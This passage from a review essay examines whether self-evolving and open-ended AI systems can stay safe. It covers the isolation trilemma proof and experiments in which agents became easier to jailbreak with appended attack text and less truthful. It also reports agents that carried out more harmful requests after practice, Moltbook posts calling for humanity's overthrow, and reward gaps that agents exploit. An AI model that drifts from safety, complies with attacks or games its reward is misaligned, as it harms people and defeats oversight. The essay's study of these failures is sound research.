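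The paper argues for this view without an experiment that compares joint systems with closed ones. Its closest evidence comes from Go, where other researchers found strategies that beat programs modelled on AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Self-play had made the programs superhuman but left a large gap in their defences. However, a computer search within the same game found that gap. The case therefore shows that a closed population can overlook parts of its own world, but more varied opponents might have been enough to correct that without outside information. Hughes and colleagues also warn that two systems that are each open-ended alone might interact in a way that stops both from being open-ended.

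### The isolation trilemma

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (February 2026), Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that no society of agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. The term "anthropic safety" in the paper's subtitle means safety by human standards and does not refer to the company Anthropic.

Their model treats an agent as a probability distribution over all possible texts. Safety is a distribution too, written π*, which gives the frequency with which an ideally safe agent would produce each text. Nobody can write π* down, but almost all of its probability lies on acceptable texts, the safe set. If Pₜ is the population's distribution at round t, the loss of safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

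D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / Pₜ(z)],

where the sum runs over all texts z. The divergence is zero when the population matches the ideal. It grows when the agents rarely produce something that a safe agent would produce often.

Each round of self-evolution has two steps:

1. The agents together generate N texts. They may filter these, but only by a rule that depends on their own present state.
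2. Each agent adjusts its parameters to make those N texts as probable as possible.

If Θₜ stands for the state of all the agents after round t and Dₜ for the texts of that round, isolation turns the history into a Markov chain, a sequence in which each stage depends only on the one before:

π* → Θ₀ → D₁ → Θ₁ → D₂ → Θ₂ → …

Human values influenced Θ₀ because the developers trained the original models on human text and human judgments. After that, π* does not directly influence any later step in the chain.

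A theorem called the data processing inequality applies to every such chain. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem gives

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

The agents can't know more about human values after a round than they did before it. Similarly, a scribe who copies a manuscript with a missing line can't recover that line by copying more carefully.

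Wang and colleagues use sampling to explain why a line would drop out in the first place, which the inequality doesn't explain. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it is missing from N independent samples is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np). Suppose agents refuse to explain how to poison a well in one text out of 1,000, because the request seldom comes up. The chance that a round of 1,000 texts contains no refusal is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 texts, the chance falls to 0.005%. If the behaviour were ten times rarer, 1,000 texts would miss it 90% of the time. At the original rate, the refusal would almost certainly be missing from at least one of 20 rounds of 1,000 texts.

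When a behaviour is missing, nothing in the training step directly preserves it. It might survive anyway, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so practice at refusing other requests could preserve this refusal too. Wang and colleagues address this with an assumption they call the locality of maintenance. If a round contains neither the behaviour nor anything close to it, its expected probability in the next round is at most (1 − η) times its current value, plus a small remainder, where η is a constant between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 and no remainder, one absence lowers the refusal's probability from 0.001 to 0.0009 and raises its chance of being absent next time from 37% to 41%, and each further absence raises that chance again.

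The lost probability moves to unsafe texts, which makes the population more dangerous, or to other safe texts, which makes it narrower. The divergence from π* increases in both cases.

### Where the proof stops short

The inequality shows that information about human values cannot increase, but it allows that information to stay the same. A population that keeps an exact copy of its original models loses none of it. Several of the same researchers acknowledge this gap in a later paper, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies the inequality to any target a model tries to learn. They explain that the information available to a closed loop cannot grow, but that the result does not describe how the loop uses that information, when it runs out or what state the model is in afterwards.

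How well agents use information also depends on more than how much of it they have. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes adding information, which requires new observations, from making more of the existing information accessible, which computation alone can do. By that reasoning, an isolated population could get better at applying its original values, for example by working out what they imply in new cases.

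The argument therefore depends on sampling and the locality assumption. In 1,000 samples, a behaviour with probability 0.001 is absent 37% of the time, appears once 37% of the time and appears more than once the remaining 26% of the time. Its average frequency is still one in 1,000. If the agents matched the frequencies they saw, the behaviour's expected probability would not change, but its actual probability could reach zero by chance and then never recover. Biologists call the same process in small populations genetic drift. Drift removes rare unsafe behaviours as readily as rare safe ones, so it doesn't by itself push a population towards harm. Something else has to favour the unsafe behaviour, such as a score that rewards it.

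The measure of safety is also stricter than most people would want. Suppose an ideally safe agent used four harmless greetings equally often. If a population went from doing the same to using one greeting 97% of the time and the others 1% each, its divergence from the safe agent would rise from zero to about three bits, even though it had produced nothing unsafe. The measure therefore counts loss of variety as loss of safety. Losing variety matters for open-ended evolution, but it is a different problem from agents helping people cause harm.

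Two of the remedies that Wang and colleagues propose raise a further difficulty, because they could work without new information from outside. One is a filter with hard-coded safety rules, and the other returns the agents to an earlier safe version when they drift too far. Neither needs outside information, provided the designer built the rules or stored the safe version before the start. If the filter and the stored version count as part of the system, the system is still isolated and keeps its information about π*. Evolution may be slower, because the filter or the rollback will discard some useful changes. Other proposals, such as human review and adding real-world data, do end the isolation. Wang and colleagues also suggest making the agents' output more random and periodically deleting old memories. Deleting memories cannot add information about human values, though it might remove something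 that was causing the agents to drift from them.

The theorem applies only once part of the safe behaviour has become rare enough to go missing, and its corollary is that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety. The abstract goes further and describes the combination as impossible. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey published in October, treats the trilemma as a constraint for designers to consider rather than a universal empirical law. It recommends that evaluators identify which useful changes remain possible, what oversight governs them, and how much usefulness is lost by blocking risky changes.

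### Twenty rounds of self-training

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on agents built from Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They ran two kinds of closed system for 20 rounds each. In the first, a questioner wrote problems and a solver answered them, and reinforcement learning updated both. In each round of the second, an agent discussed a topic with all the others and stored a summary in a shared memory.

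After every round, the researchers measured truthfulness and resistance to misuse. To test resistance to misuse, they took 50 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and applied an automated attack that appends text designed to make a model comply. They recorded how often the attack succeeded, as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and rated the harm in the answers from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance.

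| System | Resistance to attack | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner and solver | Attack success rose steadily; harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 | Fell |
| Shared memory | Weakened more slowly | Fell more steeply |

Both systems got worse on both measures, as the argument predicts. The memory result is notable because summaries of earlier conversations can pass on errors that later agents treat as fact. But the harm score was already 3.6 before the agents had evolved much, so the experiment tracked the decline of a defence that was already weak. The experiment also had no comparison group that trained for 20 rounds with outside correction, which makes it hard to separate the effects of isolation from those of repeated training on tasks unrelated to safety.

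According to the October survey, a cleaner test would need harmless training material, a fixed set of safety questions, and a record of what the system selected, rejected or never had available. The experiment used fixed tests but did not trace the decline to particular selections. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that if safety falls in a cleaner test, researchers still have to identify which step caused it before blaming self-evolution in general.

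### A loop that ran out of new solutions

The September paper gives better evidence about novelty. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 15 rounds, again with a questioner and a solver. After each round, they fitted a small language model to the latest questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. This is close to the novelty test of Hughes and colleagues, with the small model as the observer.

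The extra difficulty fell to zero by round 3. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and had dropped to 28.9% by round 15. Across eight sampled solutions to each of 500 problems, the average number of distinct correct methods per problem fell 47% between the peak and the last round, from 2.64 to 1.41. Performance also rose and then declined with a different model and on programming tasks.

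According to the implementation notes, however, this loop checked its answers against known correct ones. It deteriorated despite receiving this outside information about mathematics, so the inequality cannot explain the decline. Repeated training on the model's own most confident solutions is a likelier cause. A modest amount of outside material did help. When the researchers stopped the loop early and then added problems from public collections, the average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 53.6 to 55.7, even though the model still wrote the solutions itself.

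*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly attributes stagnation to loops that no longer produce information their learners can absorb. It recommends that systems actively seek information and expand their own capacity over time.

### How isolated was Moltbook?

Moltbook, the network in the title of the February paper, is a forum modelled on Reddit that opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026. Wang and colleagues describe it as a closed ecosystem and use it to illustrate their theory. They report that agents developed a religion called Crustafarianism, applauded a call for machines to break their shackles, and added detail to a plan to destroy human civilisation. One agent replied to a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same stock compliment several times. Others took up a proposal for a compressed machine language of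 256 symbols.

Some of these cases allow a milder reading. When one agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others warned against using it and advised its owner to replace it. Wang and colleagues classify the exchange as collusion because the agents who replied joined in the joke, but their advice was sound.

The larger problem is that people could influence the network in several ways. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Anyone with the right key could post as an agent. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, roughly 12% of those registered, had posted or commented. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that human-written files also set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

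Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous. Li then traced several episodes that had attracted attention, using the same timing test and a 44-hour shutdown after which operators had to reconnect their agents.

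| Episode | Reading by Wang and colleagues | Li's evidence about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Crustafarianism | Agents confirm one another's fictions | First poster had irregular timing; share of posts fell 2.9-fold after the shutdown |
| Hostility to humanity | Safety training erodes in long exchanges | First poster had mixed timing; share fell 7.2-fold |
| Secret languages | Agents abandon human-readable speech | Unclear; share fell 1.6-fold |
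| WinWard's call to "Wake the Machine" | Agents flatter and amplify a peer | WinWard was one of four coordinated accounts that wrote 32% of all comments |

Li's percentages should be treated with caution. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that an agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, a connection failed or its owner's laptop shut down. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active agents still running acted irregularly, with typical gaps of under four minutes between actions. The busiest acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to manage by hand. Unlike Li's analysis, this one counted comments as well as posts, but it shows that automated agents can easily have irregular timing. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the shutdown. In one, human-operated agents returned first, and in another, autonomous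 agents resumed before their operators came back.

None of this shows that Moltbook was closed, since even a script that posts a hundred times a second carries out what its owner wrote. The agents also interacted less than the theory of mutual reinforcement requires. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents reciprocated attention in only about 1% of cases. Wang and colleagues also don't describe any retraining of the agents' models on Moltbook posts, which is the process their theorem covers.

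Moltbook is better evidence that outside information can damage a population as well as correct it, because much of its alarming content probably came from people. A designer who opens a sandbox to prevent drift therefore has to choose which information to let in.

### What a game's rules can correct

A system can be cut off from one standard while being constantly checked against another. The September paper notes that the assumption behind the inequality fails when a system is checked against the truth from outside the loop. The rules of Go provide such a check on how to win, because they determine who has won each match, however strange the players' style has become. If a population forgets how to defend a corner, it starts losing there and has a reason to relearn the skill. Each round therefore adds outside information to the Markov chain for how to win, but not to the chain for human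 values.

Agents in the foraging game would keep learning to find berries for as long as it ran, but they would learn nothing about whether to starve a weaker agent unless starving it lost them berries. In OpenAI's experiment, the hiders that trapped the seekers in a corner received no signal that anyone might object. Sometimes the game rewards behavior that people would also approve of, as when other agents punish greedy pickers and restraint increases an agent's reward, but the rules then support restraint only as long as the reward lasts.

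The hiders' networks started from random numbers, so they had no human values to lose, and the creatures in Tierra had none either. The trilemma's claim about safety therefore has little bearing on classic experiments in open-ended evolution. It matters for agents built on language models, which bring some human values into the game along with their knowledge of forts and ramps. If the game rewards only winning, training maintains those values only where they help the agents win.

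In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) makes the most developed case for closed systems and finds the same weak point. Schaul, who also co-wrote the paper by Hughes and colleagues, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and stays in line with what an outside observer wants, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough computing resources. He imagines a circle of philosophers who debate undisturbed for millennia, and a program that writes proofs, has software check them and accumulates lemmas until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote.

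Schaul acknowledges that the proof checker makes that example unusually favourable. In most domains, agents in a closed system cannot learn the observer's wishes directly, so they must learn from a substitute such as a score. Reinforcement learning can correct only behaviour that scores badly, not the score itself. If the agents find a gap between the score and the observer's wishes, further learning will widen it. Schaul proposes having agents play many narrow language games, each with a reliable score, and selecting the games that turn out to be useful, though someone or something must still judge which those are. He expects that people building a superhuman system would keep checking it and intervene during training, which would end the isolation.

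A designer can also write a value into the rules before closing the game, for instance by having the game take ten berries from any agent that traps another. The game would then enforce that value in every round without outside help, but only against harms the designer thought of in advance. To catch other harms, someone has to watch what the agents invent and change the rules in response.

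## The view that safety cannot be guaranteed in advance when agents keep innovating

A designer who watches the agents and changes the rules can repair harm, but cannot guarantee in advance that none will occur. Some researchers argue that nobody can guarantee this for an open-ended system, however much outside information the system receives. Such a system is meant to produce behaviour its designer did not foresee, so a safety test covers only the behaviour that existed at the time of the test.

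### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that are easily confused. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which normally includes doing no harm even if nobody writes that down. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm selects for. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn. To show how the three differ, Ecoffet and colleagues treat biological evolution as if it had been a search for beneficial intelligence.

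| Level | Biological evolution | The foraging game |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Beneficial general intelligence | Agents that search the grid well and don't starve one another |
| Explicit incentives | Survive and reproduce | Agents with more berries leave more copies |
| Agent incentives | Hunger, sexual desire | Head for anything red |

An explicit incentive can leave out part of what the owner wants. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The agents' own incentives can also drift away from the explicit ones when the surroundings change. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Foragers that evolved where every red thing was a berry would walk straight to a red poisonous mushroom if the designer added one, even though colour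 was never part of the fitness function.

Both gaps also occur in ordinary machine learning, but Ecoffet and colleagues think they are harder to control in open-ended search because the designer's influence is so indirect. In what they call directed search, the explicit incentive is nearly a translation of the objective. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will make a system creative. The rule that organisms survive and reproduce contains nothing about intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to someone who regulates an economy or designs an online game world. The designer of a classifier that mistakes foxes for dogs can add pictures of foxes. If foragers begin to starve one another, the designer can change how berries grow or fine the culprits, but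 the whole population will then adapt to the change, perhaps in an equally unwelcome way.

A gap is not always bad. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, exists because humans pursue ends other than leaving as many descendants as possible. Most work on AI safety tries to tie an agent closely to a good objective, for fear of what a powerful agent would do with a slightly wrong one. A designer of open-ended search may instead hope that the agents outgrow their explicit incentives, but cannot specify in which direction. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of danger, which depends on whether the agents end up further from the ideal objective.

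The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Biologists also disagree about how similar the results would be if evolution ran again. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore offer "few confident recommendations". They would first like to find out how predictable open-ended systems are, for instance by stopping a run, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge.

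The fox breeders chose every parent and kept the animals on a farm, whereas the bees and toads multiplied in the wild, where nobody controlled what they met or ate. The bee and toad cases therefore illustrate the importance of containment at least as much as the unpredictability of breeding.

### A safety certificate that expires

Sheth and colleagues formalize this argument by defining safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks even when what the system produces is new. Engineers often define safety as the absence of errors, but nobody can list in advance the errors of a system that is expected to do unforeseen things.

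In simplified notation, let R(A | t) be the risk an observer assigns to an artefact A after watching until time t, and let ε be the highest acceptable risk. The observer certifies the system at time t if R(A | t) ≤ ε for the artefacts under review. The certificate fails if the system later produces an artefact whose risk is above ε. Suppose a reviewer of the foraging game accepts a 5% risk that one agent will starve another. At generation 100 all the agents roam, so the reviewer puts the risk at 1% and certifies the game. By generation 400 some agents have learned to pen others into a corner, and the risk is 30%, so the certificate fails even though the assessment at generation 100 was correct.

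Sheth and colleagues derive the unpredictability behind this view from the novelty condition, which requires that later artefacts keep surprising an observer who has stopped watching. They assume that a higher loss means the observer gave the artefact a lower probability. This is true of any single artefact under the usual loss functions, but not always of averages. Suppose an observer gives one artefact a probability of 0.5 in every run, and another 0.9 in half the runs and 0.2 in the rest. The second artefact has the higher average loss (1.24 bits against 1) but also the higher average probability (0.55 against 0.5). The error barely affects their argument, since they could use the loss itself to measure surprise.

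A more serious difficulty is that surprising behaviour need not be risky. Foragers could satisfy the novelty condition forever by inventing stranger dances, while the risk stayed at zero. The certificate expires only if the agents are capable of harmful behaviour and their search eventually finds it. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula for misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, and the same is true of risk. Novelty prevents a designer from certifying a system by foreseeing and checking everything it will do, but the designer might still certify it by limiting what any behaviour could affect.

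They also argue that open-ended systems are harder to predict than ordinary reinforcement learning, where an observer who knows the reward can at least expect behaviour that earns a lot of it. Many of the games in this field do have a reward, but knowing it helps less than one might hope. An observer who knew the reward in hide-and-seek could expect the seekers to get better at finding hiders, but would have had no reason to expect them to do it by riding on boxes.

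### Safety tests before and after practice

The best evidence that safety tests go out of date comes from agents that learn from their own experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used seven language models from 2024 and 2025 without changing the models themselves. The agents practised harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, stored short notes on what had worked, and retrieved the three most relevant notes before each new task. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many they carried out.

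Practice made every model less safe on all three sets of tests. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the agents kept adding notes as they worked, the rate rose early and never returned to its starting level, and safety fell further in runs of more than 800 steps. Longer prompts did not cause the rise, since in this version of the experiment GPT-4o reached 51% with its notes but only 38% when the researchers replaced them with extra instructions of the same length.

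Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the notes, which described how to finish a task but almost never when to refuse one. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests similar causes: developers usually add safety training late, where it may be shallow, and repeated practice strengthens an agent's focus on reaching its goal.

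In this experiment, a safety certificate issued before the agents practiced would no longer have been valid afterward. However, the agents had become more willing to do familiar things and had not invented new ones. The change went in the same direction in all seven models, and repeating a fixed test was enough to detect it. The experiment is a good reason to keep testing agents that learn, but it gives less support to the idea that new behavior cannot be predicted. It also involved single agents at work rather than populations in a game.

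### What the agents' outputs are connected to

Chess programs have surprised their makers for decades without hurting anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, to explain what it calls Vingean uncertainty. As a system becomes more capable, people can be confident of the result it will achieve but grow less certain how it will get there. *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to a ride to the airport with a friend driving, where the passenger can predict the arrival but not the turns. Even *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which argues that unpredictability limits how well anyone can verify and control advanced systems, accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

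A predictable result can still be a bad one. Deep Blue's victories were harmless because their direct effects stopped at the board. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A person can thus be unable to imagine all of an agent's options in one domain, but able to do so in a larger one. Yudkowsky also warns that every game runs on a computer, and every computer is part of the real world. A noughts and crosses program that learned to use its transistors as a radio would have many more options than the nine squares offer.

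The mathematician Norbert Wiener had focused on the connection between a game and the world much earlier. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reports that draughts programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of training, with tactics that might be quite unforeseen. He worried about undesired consequences "outside the frame of the strategy of the game". A learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons, for example, would have to train on war games, because a real war would leave nobody to learn from it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Even the learning method that had worked for draughts would be dangerous in a machine that is connected to missiles and may act too fast for people to see in time that they should switch it off.

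Whether unpredictable agents are unsafe therefore depends on what their outputs are connected to. In a closed foraging game, an unforeseen strategy can ruin the score or the experiment, but it can harm someone outside only by getting through the game program to the host computer, or through a person who takes the result out. The host's security depends on how the program checks the agents' actions and what permissions it has, and a designer can examine both before the run, whatever the agents go on to invent. The designer might miss a fault, as with the foragers' missing check at the edge of the grid, but any software security review carries that risk, and it does not grow merely because the agents' strategies become stranger.

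The argument from unpredictability is much stronger when designers take results out of the game, which is harder to secure. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to appear when agents trained in simulation move into the real world. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries and one day produces the recipe for a dangerous virus, which becomes dangerous as soon as the wrong person reads it. Agents that can only move berries cannot write such a recipe, but language-model agents in the same game might, if the designer lets them talk and publishes what they say. How much the argument should worry a designer therefore depends on how much the agents can express and where their outputs go.

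### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that an open-ended system cannot have speed, novelty and safety at once. Speed is the rate at which the system produces artefacts, novelty is how original each artefact is, and safety is how well the artefacts stay within set limits. They call this an impossible triangle and conclude that designers must cap one of the three. In drug discovery, they would give up speed and some novelty for safety. A self-driving car needs quick and reliable responses, so novelty can be a lower priority.

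They assert the trade-off and illustrate it with examples, but do not derive it. Their definition of open-endedness does not include speed, and they give no common scale for trading novelty against safety. However, a trade-off like theirs between speed, novelty and safety does follow if people have to review every artefact in a limited amount of time. Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and needs six minutes to check a familiar strategy but an hour to understand a strange one. The reviewer can then check 80 familiar strategies a day or eight strange ones. If the game produces 80 strange strategies a day, the designer must slow it down, make it produce more familiar ones, or leave 72 unchecked.

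Automated checks or more reviewers would move that limit, and it does not matter where unchecked strategies cannot hurt anyone. Sheth and colleagues come close to saying this when they note that the risks in games and art are generally lower, so designers can accept less safety in return for fast and varied output.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) does derive a trade-off, from narrower assumptions. A system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ (true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Over an endless run, the designer wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that total risk stays bounded, and the sum of the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops.

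Now suppose the gate is a classifier, which judges a change by certain measurable features, and that unsafe changes can show any features that safe ones show. Under mild conditions on how much the two kinds overlap,

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. If the designer lets δₙ shrink as 1/n², the total risk is finite. The bound on TPRₙ then shrinks as 1/n^(2β), and for any β above one half its sum is finite too. A gate that becomes strict at this rate will, on average, accept only a finite number of improvements. The same holds for any power of n that keeps the total risk finite, but not for every schedule that does so. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, as 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite and the best classifier can in principle go on accepting improvements forever, though their number grows far more slowly than the number of steps. Scrivens gives an example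 with a million steps and a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an unsafe change at each. If the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier would let through about 87 out of a million safe changes.

A gate that accepts only changes proven safe can do better. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L · d. Every controller within m/L of the original is then safe in the situations the designer checked, and a gate that accepts only those controllers makes no errors there. It can keep accepting changes forever, but unless someone verifies a new starting point, they all stay close to a controller the designer already understood. Scrivens counts accepted changes, but a long series of small variations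 on one controller need not be open-ended.

The theorem concerns changes to parameters, so it does not prove the triangle. Scrivens also lists cases the theorem does not cover, such as a system that needs no gate because every change it can make is safe. A well-contained game may be close to that case if the only concern is harm to the outside world. If the designer also cares how the agents treat one another, unsafe changes are possible and the trade-off may apply again.

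### Objections to the argument

Sheth and colleagues consider the objection that cooperation may emerge without the designer having to impose safety. Agents that depend on one another might develop norms and enforce them, as some did when they punished greedy pickers. But according to their analysis of groups, even agents that do not want to do harm can face incentives that leave them no other choice. Emergent cooperation therefore cannot guarantee safety, though this does not show that such cooperation is unlikely. It also matters who cooperates with whom. In hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build forts together, but only to defeat the seekers.

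Another objection is that open-endedness makes agents more robust, because a population that keeps meeting new problems should cope better with the unexpected than one trained on a fixed set. Sheth and colleagues see some promise in this, and suggest using open-ended search to find weaknesses in other AI systems and developing an overseer that evolves alongside the agents it judges. But they doubt that a system's initial alignment training will carry over to the new situations it explores. The objection is strong when the danger is that an agent fails in unfamiliar conditions, as a robot might on ice, but weak when an agent's incentives lead it to pursue the wrong thing, because it does more damage if it can do so under all conditions.

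The third objection is that safety measures are pointless if nobody can control an open-ended system. Sheth and colleagues hold that rules are useful even though they cannot cover every unsafe behaviour, because they prevent some failures and leave the system free to explore what remains. This is a good answer, but it limits their claim that open-ended systems are inherently uncontrollable, since a system that people can keep from certain behaviours is at least partly under control. Whether enough remains for the system to keep inventing depends on which behaviours the rules exclude.

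In a 2025 version of their paper, Sheth and colleagues also consider the objections that too much caution will hold the field back and that safety work can wait until the systems become dangerous. They accept that prioritizing safety may slow progress, but think designers should build it in from the start. Waiting would have carried little risk in a closed game like Tierra, though Ray chose not to. A designer whose agents already write code or use the internet has much less time to wait.

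## The view that innovation can be steered within limits

Some researchers think designers can exclude certain behaviours and also influence which of the remaining innovations survive, without setting a goal for the search. They avoid goals because, as Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue, a fixed objective can lead a search into dead ends. If robots in a maze gain fitness by getting close to the exit, selection favours a robot that drives into a cul-de-sac beside the exit over one that has started on the long way round. Novelty search instead favours robots that behave in new ways, however far they are from the exit. In two mazes with many such dead ends, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than search based on distance to the exit.

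Searching for novelty alone works poorly in a larger world. If the robots can leave the maze, they can always find another new place to go, and the search loses direction. A designer can respond by judging which novelties are worth pursuing, or by setting a minimum standard that every agent must meet to reproduce.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, took the first approach. An agent with endless tasks to choose from may practise trivial ones forever, such as laying out the same cutlery in slightly different ways. People easily recognise such tasks as boring, but formulas for "interesting" have tended to reward the wrong things. Since language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, Zhang and colleagues used one to filter the tasks. For a game with a fixed list of tasks, their algorithm works like this:

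1. It tests the agent on the tasks at intervals and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly.
2. It treats the gap between the two averages as learning progress. A wide gap means that the agent is improving at the task or forgetting it. The calculation gives extra weight to tasks at which the agent rarely succeeds.
3. It gives a language model a description of the game, the tasks the agent already does well and the candidate tasks, and asks which candidates are interesting.
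4. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then draws the next training task at random in proportion to the weights.

Suppose ten tasks in the foraging game show equal learning progress. Nine are to gather two berries, three berries and so on up to ten, and one is to guard a patch. If practice were divided by learning progress alone, guarding would get 10% of it. If the model labels the other nine tasks boring, and each therefore has a thousandth of guarding's weight, guarding gets 1/1.009 of the practice, or about 99%.

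Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They supplemented its 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 at which the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid of rooms where the agent follows instructions such as going to a ball and then opening a door. AI2-THOR is a simulated 3D kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 invented them during training and wrote the code that checked whether the agent succeeded. The baselines chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

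| Environment | Tasks learned: random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The figures are medians over ten runs. A task counted as learned when the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, or about 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, the filtered agent even learned more of the boring tasks than the agent guided by learning progress alone, presumably because an agent that can collect wood once has learned most of the skills needed to collect it seven times.

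The Crafter test was rather easy for a language model, since most people would see at once that "collect 7 wood" is a variation on "collect wood". The filter also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of interesting ones. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because some of OMNI's advantage may come from easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for tasks that were both learnable and interesting, while the baselines drew on random tasks that were often too hard.

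The paper says little about safety. It makes the benefits of more powerful AI conditional on solving safety problems, but its filter rates tasks only on how interesting they are. A designer who wanted to use the filter for safety would have to change it, because a weight of 0.001 makes a task unlikely but doesn't rule it out. In the foraging example, the nine boring tasks together would still come up about nine times in every 1,000 draws. An agent told to gather ten berries might also do so by starving its neighbour.

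Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show flaws once a system optimises against it, and they propose correcting the model with human ratings as often as necessary. Sheth and colleagues add that such models may differ from human values and let through work that is new but misleading or repetitive.

OMNI relied on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Jenny Zhang and colleagues suggested adding a model to detect when an agent was close to success but not yet earning any reward, and the 2026 StarCraft system that guides training from recordings of play does much the same. Zhang and Jeff Clune, who both created OMNI with others, also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which evolves coding agents and archives them as starting points for further changes. In October 2026, *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, by a separate group (Zhang, Wang and colleagues), used parts of the Darwin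 Gödel Machine to study how unsafe programs persist.

### A threshold in place of a goal

The second approach lets every agent that meets a minimal criterion reproduce, without ranking those that pass. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) measures what happens when the criterion becomes stricter. The experiments take place in Chromaria, a world of creatures with coloured bodies. To reproduce, a creature must move to a place where the colours on the ground match its own and plant itself there. Its body then becomes part of the ground, so each success changes where later creatures can plant themselves.

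Soros and colleagues ran each world for 350,000 reproductions and sorted the creatures' colours into 216 classes. On average, a run filled 51 classes when the required match was 95%, 178.5 when it was 87.5%, and all 216 when it was 75%. When every creature could reproduce regardless of what it did, the population again filled all the classes, but it gradually lost the ability to try to plant, and the world stopped changing. Some limit therefore helped to keep innovation going, at least in Chromaria. This is good evidence that limits and innovation are compatible, though the limit concerned competence rather than safety.

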